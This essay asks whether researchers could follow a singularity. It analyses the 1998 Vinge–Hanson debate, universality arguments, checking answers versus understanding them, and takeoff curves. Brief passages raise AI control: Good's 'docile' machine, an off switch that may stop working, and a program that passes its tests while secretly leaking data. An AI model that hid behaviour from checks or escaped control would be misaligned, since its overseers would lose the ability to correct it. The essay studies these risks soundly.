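# Can the People at the Cutting Edge of Technology Keep Up with a Singularity?

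## What is claimed, and what keeping up would mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which intelligence greater than any human's drives technological progress, making that progress much faster and much harder to understand than ever before. Most of the debate is about whether and when it will happen. A narrower question is whether the scientists and engineers who build the most advanced technology, and the communities that follow their work closely, could keep up.

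The question came up in a public exchange that the economist Robin Hanson organised in 1998. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explained that people discussing the singularity ranged too widely to examine the idea properly. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on the version that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, had been putting forward since the 1980s. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them all. The discussion then continued for two weeks in September on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped that technology would transform human life.

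In his answers, Vinge reduced his position to two points. First, superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for "another few years", a loose phrase given that he had earlier allowed until 2030. Second, such intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He added that nothing need become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" as a metaphor for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

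Put like that, the claim is fairly mild. Vinge also had a strong version, in which a superhuman world would be unknowable to us. He admitted that his intuition still favoured it, though over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. In the September posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". That is a little unfair, because the second point does make a claim about understanding, though it doesn't specify whose.

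Damien R. Sullivan, one of the thirteen commenters, challenged the claim that no one could keep up with a singularity. The claim would have to cover the people causing the change and those eagerly following their work, who know all the modern concepts of change and self-reference and continually revise their picture of the world. Sullivan wrote that the singularity seems to require that even they "won't be able to follow it as it happens", which he found "unsupported and implausible". He suspected that much of the bewilderment comes from imagining oneself standing still while progress goes past. That describes a hunter-gatherer meeting an industrial society, or anyone who felt swamped by the twentieth century, but not people who were already changing along with the technology.

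He qualified this in two ways. He suggested that perhaps the people at the cutting edge *are* the singularity, in which case it would be odd to ask whether they can follow it. He also thought the rest of the human race could come along, though this might require an "educational transcend", which seems to mean a very different kind of schooling. Sullivan had learned algebra at ten and calculus at thirteen without feeling especially gifted, and he remembered with horror the years his school spent repeating addition and ancient Mesopotamia.

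"Unsupported" and "implausible" are separate charges. On the first, Sullivan had a good case in 1998: Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind of human level could understand higher ones, at least in a general way and perhaps slowly. The second charge needs an argument of its own, and the one from standing still is weaker than it looks. In Sullivan's human examples, the people who kept up had the same kind of brain as the people who didn't. Vinge was describing a case in which that stops being true. (Sullivan's most extreme example, a chimpanzee watching Cro-Magnon humans drive its kind extinct, arguably helps Vinge more than it helps him.)

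### Where the claim came from

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. *John von Neumann*, Ulam's 1958 memoir of his late friend and fellow mathematician, recounts a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, von Neumann thought that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The paraphrase doesn't mention superhuman minds. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the passage and remarks that von Neumann still appeared to be thinking of normal progress.

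The idea of superhuman minds came from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats this as the subject's basic argument and notes that people now often call the explosion the "singularity". Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. No one did, which is a reason to be cautious about other predicted dates in this field.

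People now use more specific terms for parts of Good's idea. *Superintelligence* is a mind, or an organised system of minds, far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. *Recursive self-improvement* is the loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better. The loop could slow down and stop if each improvement were harder to find than the last. In an *intelligence explosion*, progress keeps accelerating without added human effort.

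In a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge combined von Neumann's idea of a break in history with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine, and gave a reason to expect rapid change. Animals adapt roughly as fast as natural selection allows, because their solutions have to be tested in the world itself. People can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge reasoned that a mind able to run such simulations faster still would differ from us about as much as we differ from other animals. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030.

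Vinge listed four ways the singularity might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. Most people picture only the first. Vinge called the contrasting approach *intelligence amplification*, or IA, which means raising human ability with tools, brain interfaces or biology instead of building a separate mind. Part of its appeal, he wrote towards the end of the same essay, is that it "allows our participation".

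A *takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level to far greater machine ability. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a soft takeoff as one that takes about years, with people perhaps still disputing when it began and ended, and a hard takeoff as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes "without obvious precursors". Others use different durations. *AI takeoff*, an entry on LessWrong, a site where people have long discussed AI risk, allows for a soft takeoff lasting decades, and many people would still call a takeoff of a few weeks hard. Vinge hoped for a soft takeoff, but in September 1998 he ranked a very hard one as the most likely outcome and no singularity as the second most likely, while calling it foolish to bet. According to *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, a summary of an interview he gave in 2008, he recognised that the hundred-hour version was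 a minority view among his peers.

### Four things that "keeping up" can mean

Sullivan's phrase, to follow something as it happens, combines four abilities: noticing what has happened, understanding it, foreseeing what comes next, and taking part, which includes having some say over the course of events. People usually have these abilities together, so it is easy to forget that someone can have some without the others.

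A patient who signs the consent form for a heart operation takes part in the decision, though she may have only a vague idea of what the surgeon will do. She can foresee the likely result quite well because the surgeon has told her the odds. During the operation she notices nothing. Another cardiologist who reads the notes the next morning understands every step but can't change any of them.

Vinge and his critics often had different items on this list in mind. The phrase "less understandable" concerns understanding. Vinge also wrote in the 1993 essay that the triggering event would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved", which is a failure of foresight. His description in another passage of a runaway "beyond any hope of control" concerns taking part. Refuting one of these claims does not refute the others.

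The difficulty of predicting the future is probably the weakest reason to claim that a singularity would be unlike anything before. Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, a post to the Extropians list that July, observed that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. Nobody concludes from this that people in the nineteenth century failed to understand the railway. Sullivan thought Vinge was troubled instead by an inability to imagine the possibilities at all, and he denied that we are in that position.

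In the same post, Sullivan made a concession that matters more than he seems to have realised. He expected people to be able to understand a superintelligence in principle and eventually in detail, but he allowed that the detailed understanding "might be obsolete when it came". He insisted that it would still be understanding, and it would, in the sense that the second cardiologist has understanding. *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes him as having no trouble believing in things that "move too fast" and objecting only to minds that we can't understand at all. Someone could accept all of this and still hold that people at the cutting edge would fail to keep up with events, because a detailed explanation could come after the deadline for a decision. Sullivan's defence of human understanding may be right and still not support his claim in the exchange that people could follow the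 change *as it happens*.

### Who would have to keep up

Part of the disagreement is about whether keeping up is a test for individuals or for groups. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Sullivan says he has heard that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. Companies still produce them. He took this to show that organisations are already superintelligences of a sort, and that as far as superhuman accomplishments go, "the Singularity happened already". One can accept that a community understands things no single member does without going that far.

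But keeping up also depends on individuals within the group. Members have to share what they know, mostly by talking and writing, which are slow, and someone has to make the decisions. Sullivan noted that a chief executive's decisions draw on far more prior processing than any one person could do, and this works as long as the summary the executive receives is sound and arrives in time. A research community might collectively understand a new AI system well, while no one able to stop it understood enough to see why they should.

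The other distinction is between unaided people, with today's biology and ordinary tools, and augmented people, whose abilities IA has raised. Vinge's claim is strongest for unaided people. He conceded much of it for augmented people in a later September post, where he wrote that the change would very likely be qualitatively greater than those of the past, "though augmented participants might take it in stride". This comes close to Sullivan's first qualification, that the people at the cutting edge might be the singularity. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) also allows for that possibility, since it defines the event in terms of technology with which we "create (or become)" creatures that surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

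If people count as augmented simply for keeping up, and anyone augmented counts as part of the singularity, then by definition no event could show that people had kept up with it. This mistake is easy to make because the boundary between augmented and unaugmented people is blurry. Sullivan regarded paper as an important cognitive enhancement, and Vinge wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. It is more sensible to fix the group first, for example as today's researchers with today's kind of tools, and then ask what its members could do.

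### Why the answer matters, and what could settle it

People who can't follow events can't correct them. If a powerful AI system starts to do harm, someone has to notice, work out the cause, judge what a remedy would do, and be in a position to apply it before the damage is past repair. These are the same four abilities described above, but they don't matter equally. Noticing in time and having access to an off switch can sometimes make up for poor understanding, as long as the switch still works. A householder, for example, can cut the power at the fuse box without knowing which appliance is at fault.

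Good saw part of the difficulty. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People would then depend on explanations from the machine they are trying to control, and if they couldn't check those explanations, they would have to take its docility on trust. Vinge was gloomier, and in 1993 he listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. In 1998 he sketched one route to it, in which two states race to build military superintelligence, each convinced that coming first means final victory. They spy on each other with ever better technology until only a few hours of the race remain, and then both take enormous risks. The builders in that story are as close to the cutting edge as anyone can be, and they know that something is about to happen, but they no longer have time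 to find out whether it is safe.

Overstating the case also has a drawback. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen commenters, pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after a singularity, we would have no reason to try to bring about a good one, since we couldn't anticipate the effects of what we did now. Vinge, despite his intuitions about unknowability, wrote that in a soft takeoff it would be "a matter of life and death" to speculate about what superhumans might be like.

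Nobody has observed a singularity, so all the evidence about keeping up with one is indirect. Some of it consists of arguments about minds, such as whether a superintelligence would be to us as we are to goldfish, as Vinge suggested, and whether the change would look as abrupt to those taking part as it does from outside. These arguments can show what is possible in principle, but we can't get a timetable from them. A timetable requires comparing models of how fast a takeoff could go with what psychologists and historians know about how fast people learn, and the models are only as good as their assumptions. Experiments can measure whether people judge AI work correctly and learn from it, although the systems tested fall short of superintelligence. Observers can watch AI companies and software teams, where machines already do part of the work and people have to decide how much of it to read.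 Mathematics is an unusually clean case because a computer can verify a proof that no one yet understands. People close to the work also offer forecasts and testimony; they have the best view of it, and many have a stake in how it turns out.

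## Could people understand what a more capable mind produces?

Vinge supported his claim about understanding mainly by comparing people's position among superhuman minds to a goldfish's position among people. A goldfish lives among the products of human thought, such as the glass, the pump and the feeding times, and more time in the bowl won't help it work out what they are for. In one of the September posts by Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He thought the flexibility of the human mind had let people cope with earlier upheavals, but probably wouldn't be enough for one this large. But chimpanzees are very different from goldfish. They use tools and learn by watching people, so the comparison leaves open how much we would miss.

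Vinge based his claim partly on the idea that faster simulation would bring faster progress, but speed alone isn't enough to support it. The philosopher Max More, another commenter, pointed out that Vinge had already conceded that a very fast dog still can't play chess.

The rest of Vinge's reasoning was about how superhuman minds might be put together. People have separate, fairly stable minds and exchange information through speech, which carries little at a time. Vinge imagined minds that share thoughts at high and variable bandwidth, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and enlarge or shrink their self-awareness as a task requires. He suspected that good and evil would lose their meaning among such minds, because our ideas of them assume isolated individuals. In reply to his critics, he admitted that several of his points depended on assumptions about superhumans that he had drawn from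 distributed computer systems.

A superhuman mind can sound strange and still be comprehensible. Vinge described the possibility in a few sentences that his readers could follow. Hanson similarly argued in reply that Vinge had reached these ideas by applying concepts of mind that people already have.

### Goldfish, insects and prediction

Hanson also rejected the idea that no creature can understand anything much above its own mental level. He thought the important step came when our ancestors acquired general language. Theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a huge range of claims, and restricted ones, which can't. Goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought about anything. A mind that can think abstractly and already knows a good deal about minds may lack some concept needed to understand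 a stronger mind, but Hanson saw little reason to think it couldn't learn the concept from someone else or develop it unaided. He mentioned how much researchers had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work.

Hanson's argument is a good answer to the goldfish comparison, but it concerns only the general nature of another mind. Anyone can quickly understand that IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, worked largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, but they still wouldn't know why it made a particular move.

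Finney (1998), a programmer on the Extropians list, compared people facing a superhuman mind to insects facing people. Insects probably don't understand anything in our sense, so he suggested considering what they can predict instead. A butterfly's instincts amount to a simple model of the world, in which large animals are a possible threat and the right response is to get away. Some people do chase butterflies, so the model is correct, though limited. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humanity without understanding human thought at all. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the aspects of superhuman behaviour that show up at their own level, without coming close to appreciating the rest.

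He was right that prediction doesn't require full understanding, but his example is less comforting than he suggested. A butterfly's instincts can help it escape a child with a net, but not a plough or an insecticide. The insects that thrive around people are those whose way of life happens to survive what people do, and natural selection adapted them to it through a great many deaths. People who want a say in what happens also need to predict much more than a cockroach does.

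Bostrom separated three claims that discussions of the singularity often combine: that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. The third could be false even if the other two were true. He thought some predictions were fairly safe, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also argued that a superintelligence would have the power to make the world fit its values, so anyone who knew those values could roughly predict the outcome. He based his predictions on it having its makers' values, though he allowed that a serious mistake in creating it could prevent this. He added that even someone who knew its values might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them, or to imagine what living in the result would be like.

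Michael Nielsen, a physicist who also commented, thought people were defining "predictable" too strictly. Nobody knew for certain that Clinton would beat Dole in 1996, but the odds were very far from even. Physical and computational limits also apply to any mind, however clever. Signalling faster than light, for instance, appears to be impossible, and Nielsen expected researchers to find more limits without knowing the details of future technology. He also cautioned that understanding something does not necessarily allow us to predict it. Seismologists understand earthquakes quite well but can't say which day one will come. Finney's insects are an example of the reverse, prediction without understanding.

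In his answer to Hanson, Vinge conceded that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no greater than a human intellect. Such a creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. A huge number of unconscious processes would gather and compare information, and the self-aware part would use the results to make decisions. Vinge saw this as an extension of our own situation, since we are probably aware of very little of what goes on in our heads. We might be able to talk to such a creature quite easily, but it might not be able to tell us much about its intuitions, given how badly people explain theirs.

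After this, Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and he granted that there might be styles of thought radically different from ours. He thought the remaining dispute was about timing, because most people would accept that the world could become very hard to imagine over a billion years, while Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. *Vernor Vinge*, Brand's summary of a later talk, reports though that Vinge still expected a transformation so profound that the other side of it is unknowable.

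### What universal computation guarantees

Sullivan took a more ambitious argument from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a *universal* machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine, given a description of that machine on its tape. Most computer scientists accept the Church–Turing thesis, which is that a universal machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can.

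In his July 1998 post, Sullivan argued that a person could, in principle, carry out every step that a superintelligence carries out. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the rules of a universal Turing machine, and people who expect computers to become superintelligent already assume that thinking is this kind of computation. "If the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer," he wrote. In his view, anyone who believes that some thoughts are intrinsically beyond human understanding has to suppose some power beyond Turing machines, and he found it slightly incoherent to arrive at that belief by way of AI.

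In his comment for Hanson, he made the same point by comparing the gap between us and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. The second has about 4,000 times as much memory, but both are computers. He doubted that anything differs from us the way a computer differs from a wristwatch. He did allow that some ideas might have more parts than our memories can hold, which is a larger exception than it sounds.

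The physicist David Deutsch makes a fuller case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people are "universal explainers", because a mind that can create explanations can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. Other minds may be faster or have more memory, but he thinks people can make up for both with technology. Deutsch also argues that a limit to what we can explain would undermine the explanations we already have, because whatever lay beyond the limit could affect things on our side of it. He compares believing in such a region to believing in gods who intervene in the world.

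The philosopher Colin McGinn took the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't reach that property. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. His main candidate for something closed to us was whatever connects the brain with consciousness. We know consciousness only through introspection and the brain only through the senses, and he concluded that neither lets us form a concept that would join the two. He thought the connection was still part of nature, and that a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

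Deutsch and McGinn disagree about whether human thought is already fully general. If Hanson is right that language marks a threshold, McGinn can't simply extend the series from rats through monkeys to humans, although his argument about consciousness doesn't depend on that series. Neither side can produce a decisive case, because nobody can state a truth that no human can understand, and people who have failed to explain something so far may just need longer. Sullivan acknowledged this difficulty, calling his view a "very vague thesis" and adding that he might never know if he was wrong.

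Even if Sullivan is right about universality, it doesn't follow that a person who can carry out a process can understand it. In *Singularity Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky imagines a human-level worker named Carol who runs a superintelligence by performing the operations on a tape one by one. The work is very repetitive and takes up her whole awareness, so she gets bored. She is emulating the computer as Sullivan said a person could, but she doesn't see the higher levels of organisation in what she is running and doesn't know what the superintelligence is thinking.

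The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from computational theory that ordinary AI could never lead to superintelligence. Chalmers replied that intelligence doesn't depend only on computational class, since Turing-level systems range from mice to apes to ordinary people to Einstein. He was defending the possibility of superintelligence, but his reply also counts against Sullivan. If belonging to that class doesn't give a mouse Einstein's understanding, it can't by itself give us a superintelligence's. Sullivan could rightly answer that a person, unlike a mouse, can follow written rules, but that ability only puts us in Carol's position.

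Time is a separate difficulty. If Carol performed one step a second and never slept, she would need nearly 32 years to reproduce what a processor running at a billion steps a second does in one second. Sullivan's own example was an 8086, a processor Intel introduced in 1978, trying to crack encryption keys that a far more advanced "786" generated and changed every day. The 8086 might eventually find Monday's key, but the 786 would have changed keys many times by then. He claimed that a broad-minded person could understand anything a superior being could do, "given time and data". But people trying to follow events have limited time, and the universality argument shows at most what they could understand with unlimited time.

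A defender of Sullivan can fairly say that people rarely understand things by replaying every step. An engineer can work out the pressure in a tyre without tracking a single molecule. Much of what a superintelligence does may have similar shortcuts, and if it wanted to help, it could look for explanations short enough for us. But universality doesn't guarantee that a short explanation exists, or that anyone will find it soon. Nielsen gave an example from human science. In 1982 two groups of physicists proved that quantum mechanics rules out any device for copying unknown quantum states. Their proof used only elementary facts known since the 1920s, so anyone who knew the subject well could have found it about half a century earlier.

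Ted Chiang's short story *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, published in *Nature* in 2000, describes a world in which human scientists can't keep up. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", whose minds far surpass ours, now do the science and share their findings directly from brain to brain, which ordinary people can't do. Human journals get second-hand accounts. Many human scientists have left the field, and the rest try to interpret the metahumans' work by studying their publications, taking apart their devices and observing their laboratories from a distance. The editorial defends this work as worthwhile and ends by reminding readers that ordinary humans invented the technology that made metahumans possible.

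A story isn't evidence that any of this would happen, but nothing in this one contradicts Sullivan. The human scientists understand a fair amount and keep learning, though they no longer have any part in deciding what research is done next.

### Finding an answer and checking one

People wouldn't need to follow every step of a more capable mind's work if they could check the result, and for some problems checking an answer is far easier than finding it. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. One way to find them is to divide by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) until one works, which happens on the twenty-fourth attempt and gives 89 × 97. A person who is handed that answer can confirm it with one multiplication, whether or not the source is trustworthy.

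The difference grows quickly with the size of the number. If both factors have ten digits, the same method may take hundreds of millions of divisions, while checking the answer by school multiplication takes about a hundred one-digit products. Mathematicians have much better methods of factoring, but no publicly known method lets ordinary computers factor the roughly 600-digit numbers that many encryption systems rely on. Computer scientists generally suspect that many problems have no quick way to find an answer, even though an answer is quick to check. Nielsen listed the mathematical question behind this suspicion among those still open in 1998.

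A weaker mind can sometimes check a stronger one's work, which is good news for people. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest, by having computers verify proofs line by line.

But multiplying 89 by 97 doesn't show how the stranger found the factors, or help anyone factor the next number. Medicine has many similar cases. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Until then they had good evidence that it relieved pain, but much less idea of what else it might do or when it would fail. People can check that a result is right in particular cases, but they usually need to understand it to know when it will stop being right.

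A check also covers only what someone thought to ask for. A program that always sorts a list of names correctly, but also sends a copy to a stranger, will pass any test of sorting. Factoring doesn't have this problem, because an answer is correct whenever the two numbers multiply to give the third. Few of the things people might want from a superintelligence can be defined so completely. Vinge recalled having suggested, perhaps through one of his characters, that after a singularity any goal would be attainable if a human could state it and someone could measure its success objectively. He agreed that Nielsen had shown this to be too generous, since some clear goals would remain impossible. Both conditions are also hard to meet, much as it is hard to write a contract that covers everything.

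For other questions, there is no easy way to check the answer. If a chess program recommends a quiet bishop move as the best on the board, nobody knows a short calculation that would confirm it, because the claim concerns every possible reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. The program usually wins, which may be a good reason to play the move, but a player who does so for that reason is relying on its record without checking the move itself. Only experiments can settle how reliably human judges do better than trusting such a record.

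### What it means for a group to understand something

Sullivan remarked that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, which suggests that the community of researchers might keep up even if individuals fell behind. Hanson went further. He allowed that there might be a ceiling on how complex a thing one person can cope with, but he denied that any such ceiling applies to all of humanity together.

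If nobody at Boeing understands the whole aircraft, the company's understanding must be spread across its people. Roughly, someone knows how each part works, and some people know how the parts affect each other without knowing everything inside them. They also know whom to ask. When a door seal leaks at altitude, an engineer who has never designed a seal can find the person who has. By this standard, a group understands something if it can answer the questions that matter about it while the answers are still useful, even if an answer has to pass through ten people.

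Written records don't do this on their own. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and another of the commenters, mentioned pyramid-building and Roman concrete as techniques that were lost when their civilisations collapsed. Nobody who knew how to build the pyramids was left, even though the pyramids were still standing.

Sandberg also described why the arrangement gets harder to maintain. As knowledge grows, fewer people have an overview, so people specialise, and the possible combinations of specialities multiply. Ten fields make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A group might understand each part of a system perfectly and still miss what happens when two parts interact. Alexander Chislenko, a computer scientist who also wrote a comment, was more hopeful. He expected periods of growth too fast for unaugmented individuals to analyse, but thought large research organisations might have increasingly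 accurate models of the whole system and predict its behaviour better than any of their predecessors.

Still, the 747 is a favourable example, because people designed it. They had to divide it into pieces that one engineer or a small team could manage. A mind with a much larger memory wouldn't need to do that, and it might produce a design in which nearly everything depends on everything else. Adding more human specialists wouldn't help much then, because no piece would be small enough to give to any of them. Sullivan's exception, for ideas with more parts than our memories can hold, matters here. Hanson's claim about humanity as a whole holds only for things that somebody can divide up.

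Vinge wrote in 1998 that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful software systems might be best described in biological terms. He thought that for very large systems this approach would probably be more reliable than conventional engineering, even where lives depended on the result. He pointed out that people had relied on unpredictable animals for life-critical work before, and gave Lassie as an example. A shepherd who knows nothing about a dog's brain may know very well what the dog will do, from long experience with that dog and others like it. Nobody would have that experience with a mind that had just appeared.

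Biology offers some encouragement. Nobody designed the human body to be easy to understand, but it has organs and cells that specialists can study more or less separately. A superhuman design might also have parts that people could pick out, even if its maker never intended them to. Understanding those parts could take a long time, though. William Harvey published his account of the circulation of the blood in 1628, and physiologists are still studying the heart.

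## Would the change seem smooth to those taking part in it?

Most of the arguments about understanding assume people with today's brains, but the roboticist Hans Moravec had in mind people who change along with the technology. In the 2008 interview that *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces, Vinge recalled using the word "singularity" on a panel at an AI conference at Carnegie Mellon in 1982. Moravec told him that he agreed with everything except the word. He said the transition would be smooth for someone taking part in it. He intended to "ride that curve" and expected to see quite clearly what was going on.

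By 2008 Vinge had conceded that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if we became smarter on the way. If the transition took years, new technology would probably raise the intelligence of the people living through it, but a hundred hours would hardly leave time for that.

Michael Lorrey, a member of the Extropians list, generalized the idea in one of the September 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues. He thought of a singularity as the horizon of a person's view of the future. Technology brings the horizon nearer, but it also makes people more intelligent, so they can see further ahead. They always regard themselves as ordinary humans and whatever lies ahead as superhuman, so the singularity "will NEVER be reached".

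Lorrey's version is less cheerful for most people than Moravec's. Lorrey expected anyone more than a certain number of software generations behind to become professionally and culturally obsolete, and groups within one nation to become unable to understand each other. He told those who fell behind not to feel bad, since there would always be "niches and reservations" for people of every level.

### Does the curve have a special date?

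In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay that he reposted in 2026, the writer Kevin Kelly argued from mathematics that a singularity is always near but never arrives. Under exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its present size, so dx/dt = rx and x = x₀e^(rt), where x₀ is the starting value. Moving s years along this curve multiplies every value by e^(rs) and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Someone who measures progress relative to the level around her therefore sees the same curve her grandmother saw, gentle behind her and steep ahead. Kelly concluded that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn a chart in 1800 showing that the singularity was about to happen then.

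Kelly was criticising the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) calls the fifth of his six epochs of history "The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence". In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same at every point, and that the singularity isn't a discrete event. He had meant the word to suggest the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, rather than infinity. But he objected to Kelly's use of one of his charts, which a blogger had extended to the present, arguing that nobody can validly continue a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time scale.

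His better reply was about the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in a few years, only a few thousand scientists were interested. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the second changed the world.

A fixed human ability can be a threshold of the same kind. Suppose a researcher can read 50 pages a day, and her field produces 5 relevant pages a day, a figure that doubles every year. She falls behind after about three years and four months, so there is a special date for her even though the growth is perfectly exponential. The curve looks the same from every point only to people whose abilities grow with it, so Kelly's argument depends on the assumption that Lorrey made openly.

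Some kinds of growth reach infinity at a fixed date. If improvements also speed up further improvement, the rate of growth might be proportional to the square of x, so that dx/dt = kx². The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), which goes to infinity at time T. If x is 1 in year 0 and T is year 40, then x reaches 2 in year 20, 4 in year 30 and 8 in year 35. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, like the shrinking doubling times that Yudkowsky described on the Extropians list. The time remaining is always 1/(kx), so an observer in year 20 calculates that 20 years are left, an observer in year 30 calculates 10, and both arrive at year 40. Kelly's argument doesn't apply to this kind of growth, because it covers only exponentials.

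No real quantity becomes infinite, so an equation like this has to fail before T. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a very similar curve to the history of world population and got a date of 13 November 2026. The growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

Moravec could be right about what he would experience even if x follows a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Suppose his thinking speeds up in exact proportion to x, so that when x has doubled he does two years' worth of thinking per calendar year. His experienced time, s, then satisfies ds/dt = x, and dividing dx/dt by ds/dt gives dx/ds = kx, which is ordinary exponential growth. In the example, every doubling takes him about 28 years of experienced time, including those that take everyone else ten years or a week. He never experiences the arrival of year 40, although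 a colleague with an ordinary brain would reach it after 40 years.

But he would have to keep pace completely. If his speed grew only as the square root of x, he would still reach the date, after 80 years of experience instead of 40. The calculation also deals only with speed, and More's very fast dog still couldn't play chess, however much time it had.

Kelly had another argument, which he considered more important, that doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. He thought people could see a change from one level of organisation to the next only after they had reached the new level. He imagined cavemen round a fire, one of whom excitedly points out that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. Kelly argued that this conversation could never have happened, because people who were acquiring language lacked the perspective to notice that they were doing so.

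Kelly and Moravec both expected participants to find the change smooth, but for nearly opposite reasons. Moravec thought he would see what was going on, while Kelly thought the change would seem smooth to people in Moravec's position because they wouldn't notice it. Kelly's example of language may not apply to a fast change. Language probably took many generations to develop, so nobody could compare the beginning with the end. People who live through a transformation in ten years can remember what things were like before.

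### Would they still be the same people?

Vinge answered Lorrey on 19 September 1998. He agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon, but he thought the word implied that the same person was there throughout. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo's growth into a child, which he thought was too large a change to describe as an approach to a horizon, even if someone might argue that the child is the embryo with some enhancements, since it includes everything the embryo was. He also noted that processes in distributed computer systems change readily. If some of them had human power or more, he expected strange things to happen to the idea of a lasting self, and he found it hard to think of the result as "us" moving along to better things.

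The comparison with an embryo is rather unfair, because an embryo has no memories or plans to lose. Many philosophers, following John Locke, think that memory and similar psychological connections make someone the same person over time. On that view, a researcher who gained ability gradually and remembered each earlier stage would remain the same person just as much as a seventy-year-old who remembers being ten does. Vinge's worry about distributed systems is harder to answer. If Moravec divided into two minds, both would remember the conversation at Carnegie Mellon, but they couldn't both be him in the ordinary sense.

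We want researchers to keep up partly so that they can warn everybody else. For this purpose, their values matter at least as much as their memories. A researcher might keep every memory but stop caring what happened to people who hadn't changed. He would have kept up with events, but the rest of us would benefit little.

Vinge (2005) nevertheless recommended intelligence amplification (IA), suggesting in his talk that it could allow researchers to keep up as events came closer to "the edge of the runaway". IA might not slow the transition, but it might let people give events some thought and have some control over them. Thousands of researchers were already working on IA, though many of them never thought about the singularity. Vinge also hoped that IA and the internet together would let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow what was happening and give advice.

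Vinge's friend Mike Gannis thought intelligence amplification (IA) was dangerous. As Vinge paraphrased him, evolution has left people with "millions of years of bloody baggage" at the back of their brains, while machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. If people were going to turn themselves into gods, Gannis would trust only himself to go first. Vinge agreed with everything except Gannis's choice of who should go first. He didn't think anyone could ban secret military research on IA, so he wanted public research to get much more encouragement and to benefit as many people as possible.

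Gannis was giving everyone else a reason to be wary of amplified people who kept up, without disputing that they could. But his comparison with machines is weaker now than it was in 2005, because companies train their leading AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which presumably contains some of the same baggage.

### How fast people and machines can exchange information

All of this assumes amplification arrives in time. Its most literal form is a brain–computer interface, in which electrodes record nerve cell activity and software translates it into words or cursor movements. Elon Musk has described amplification as the purpose of his company Neuralink. He thinks people have a "bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow, and that a faster connection to the brain would let us live in symbiosis with AI.

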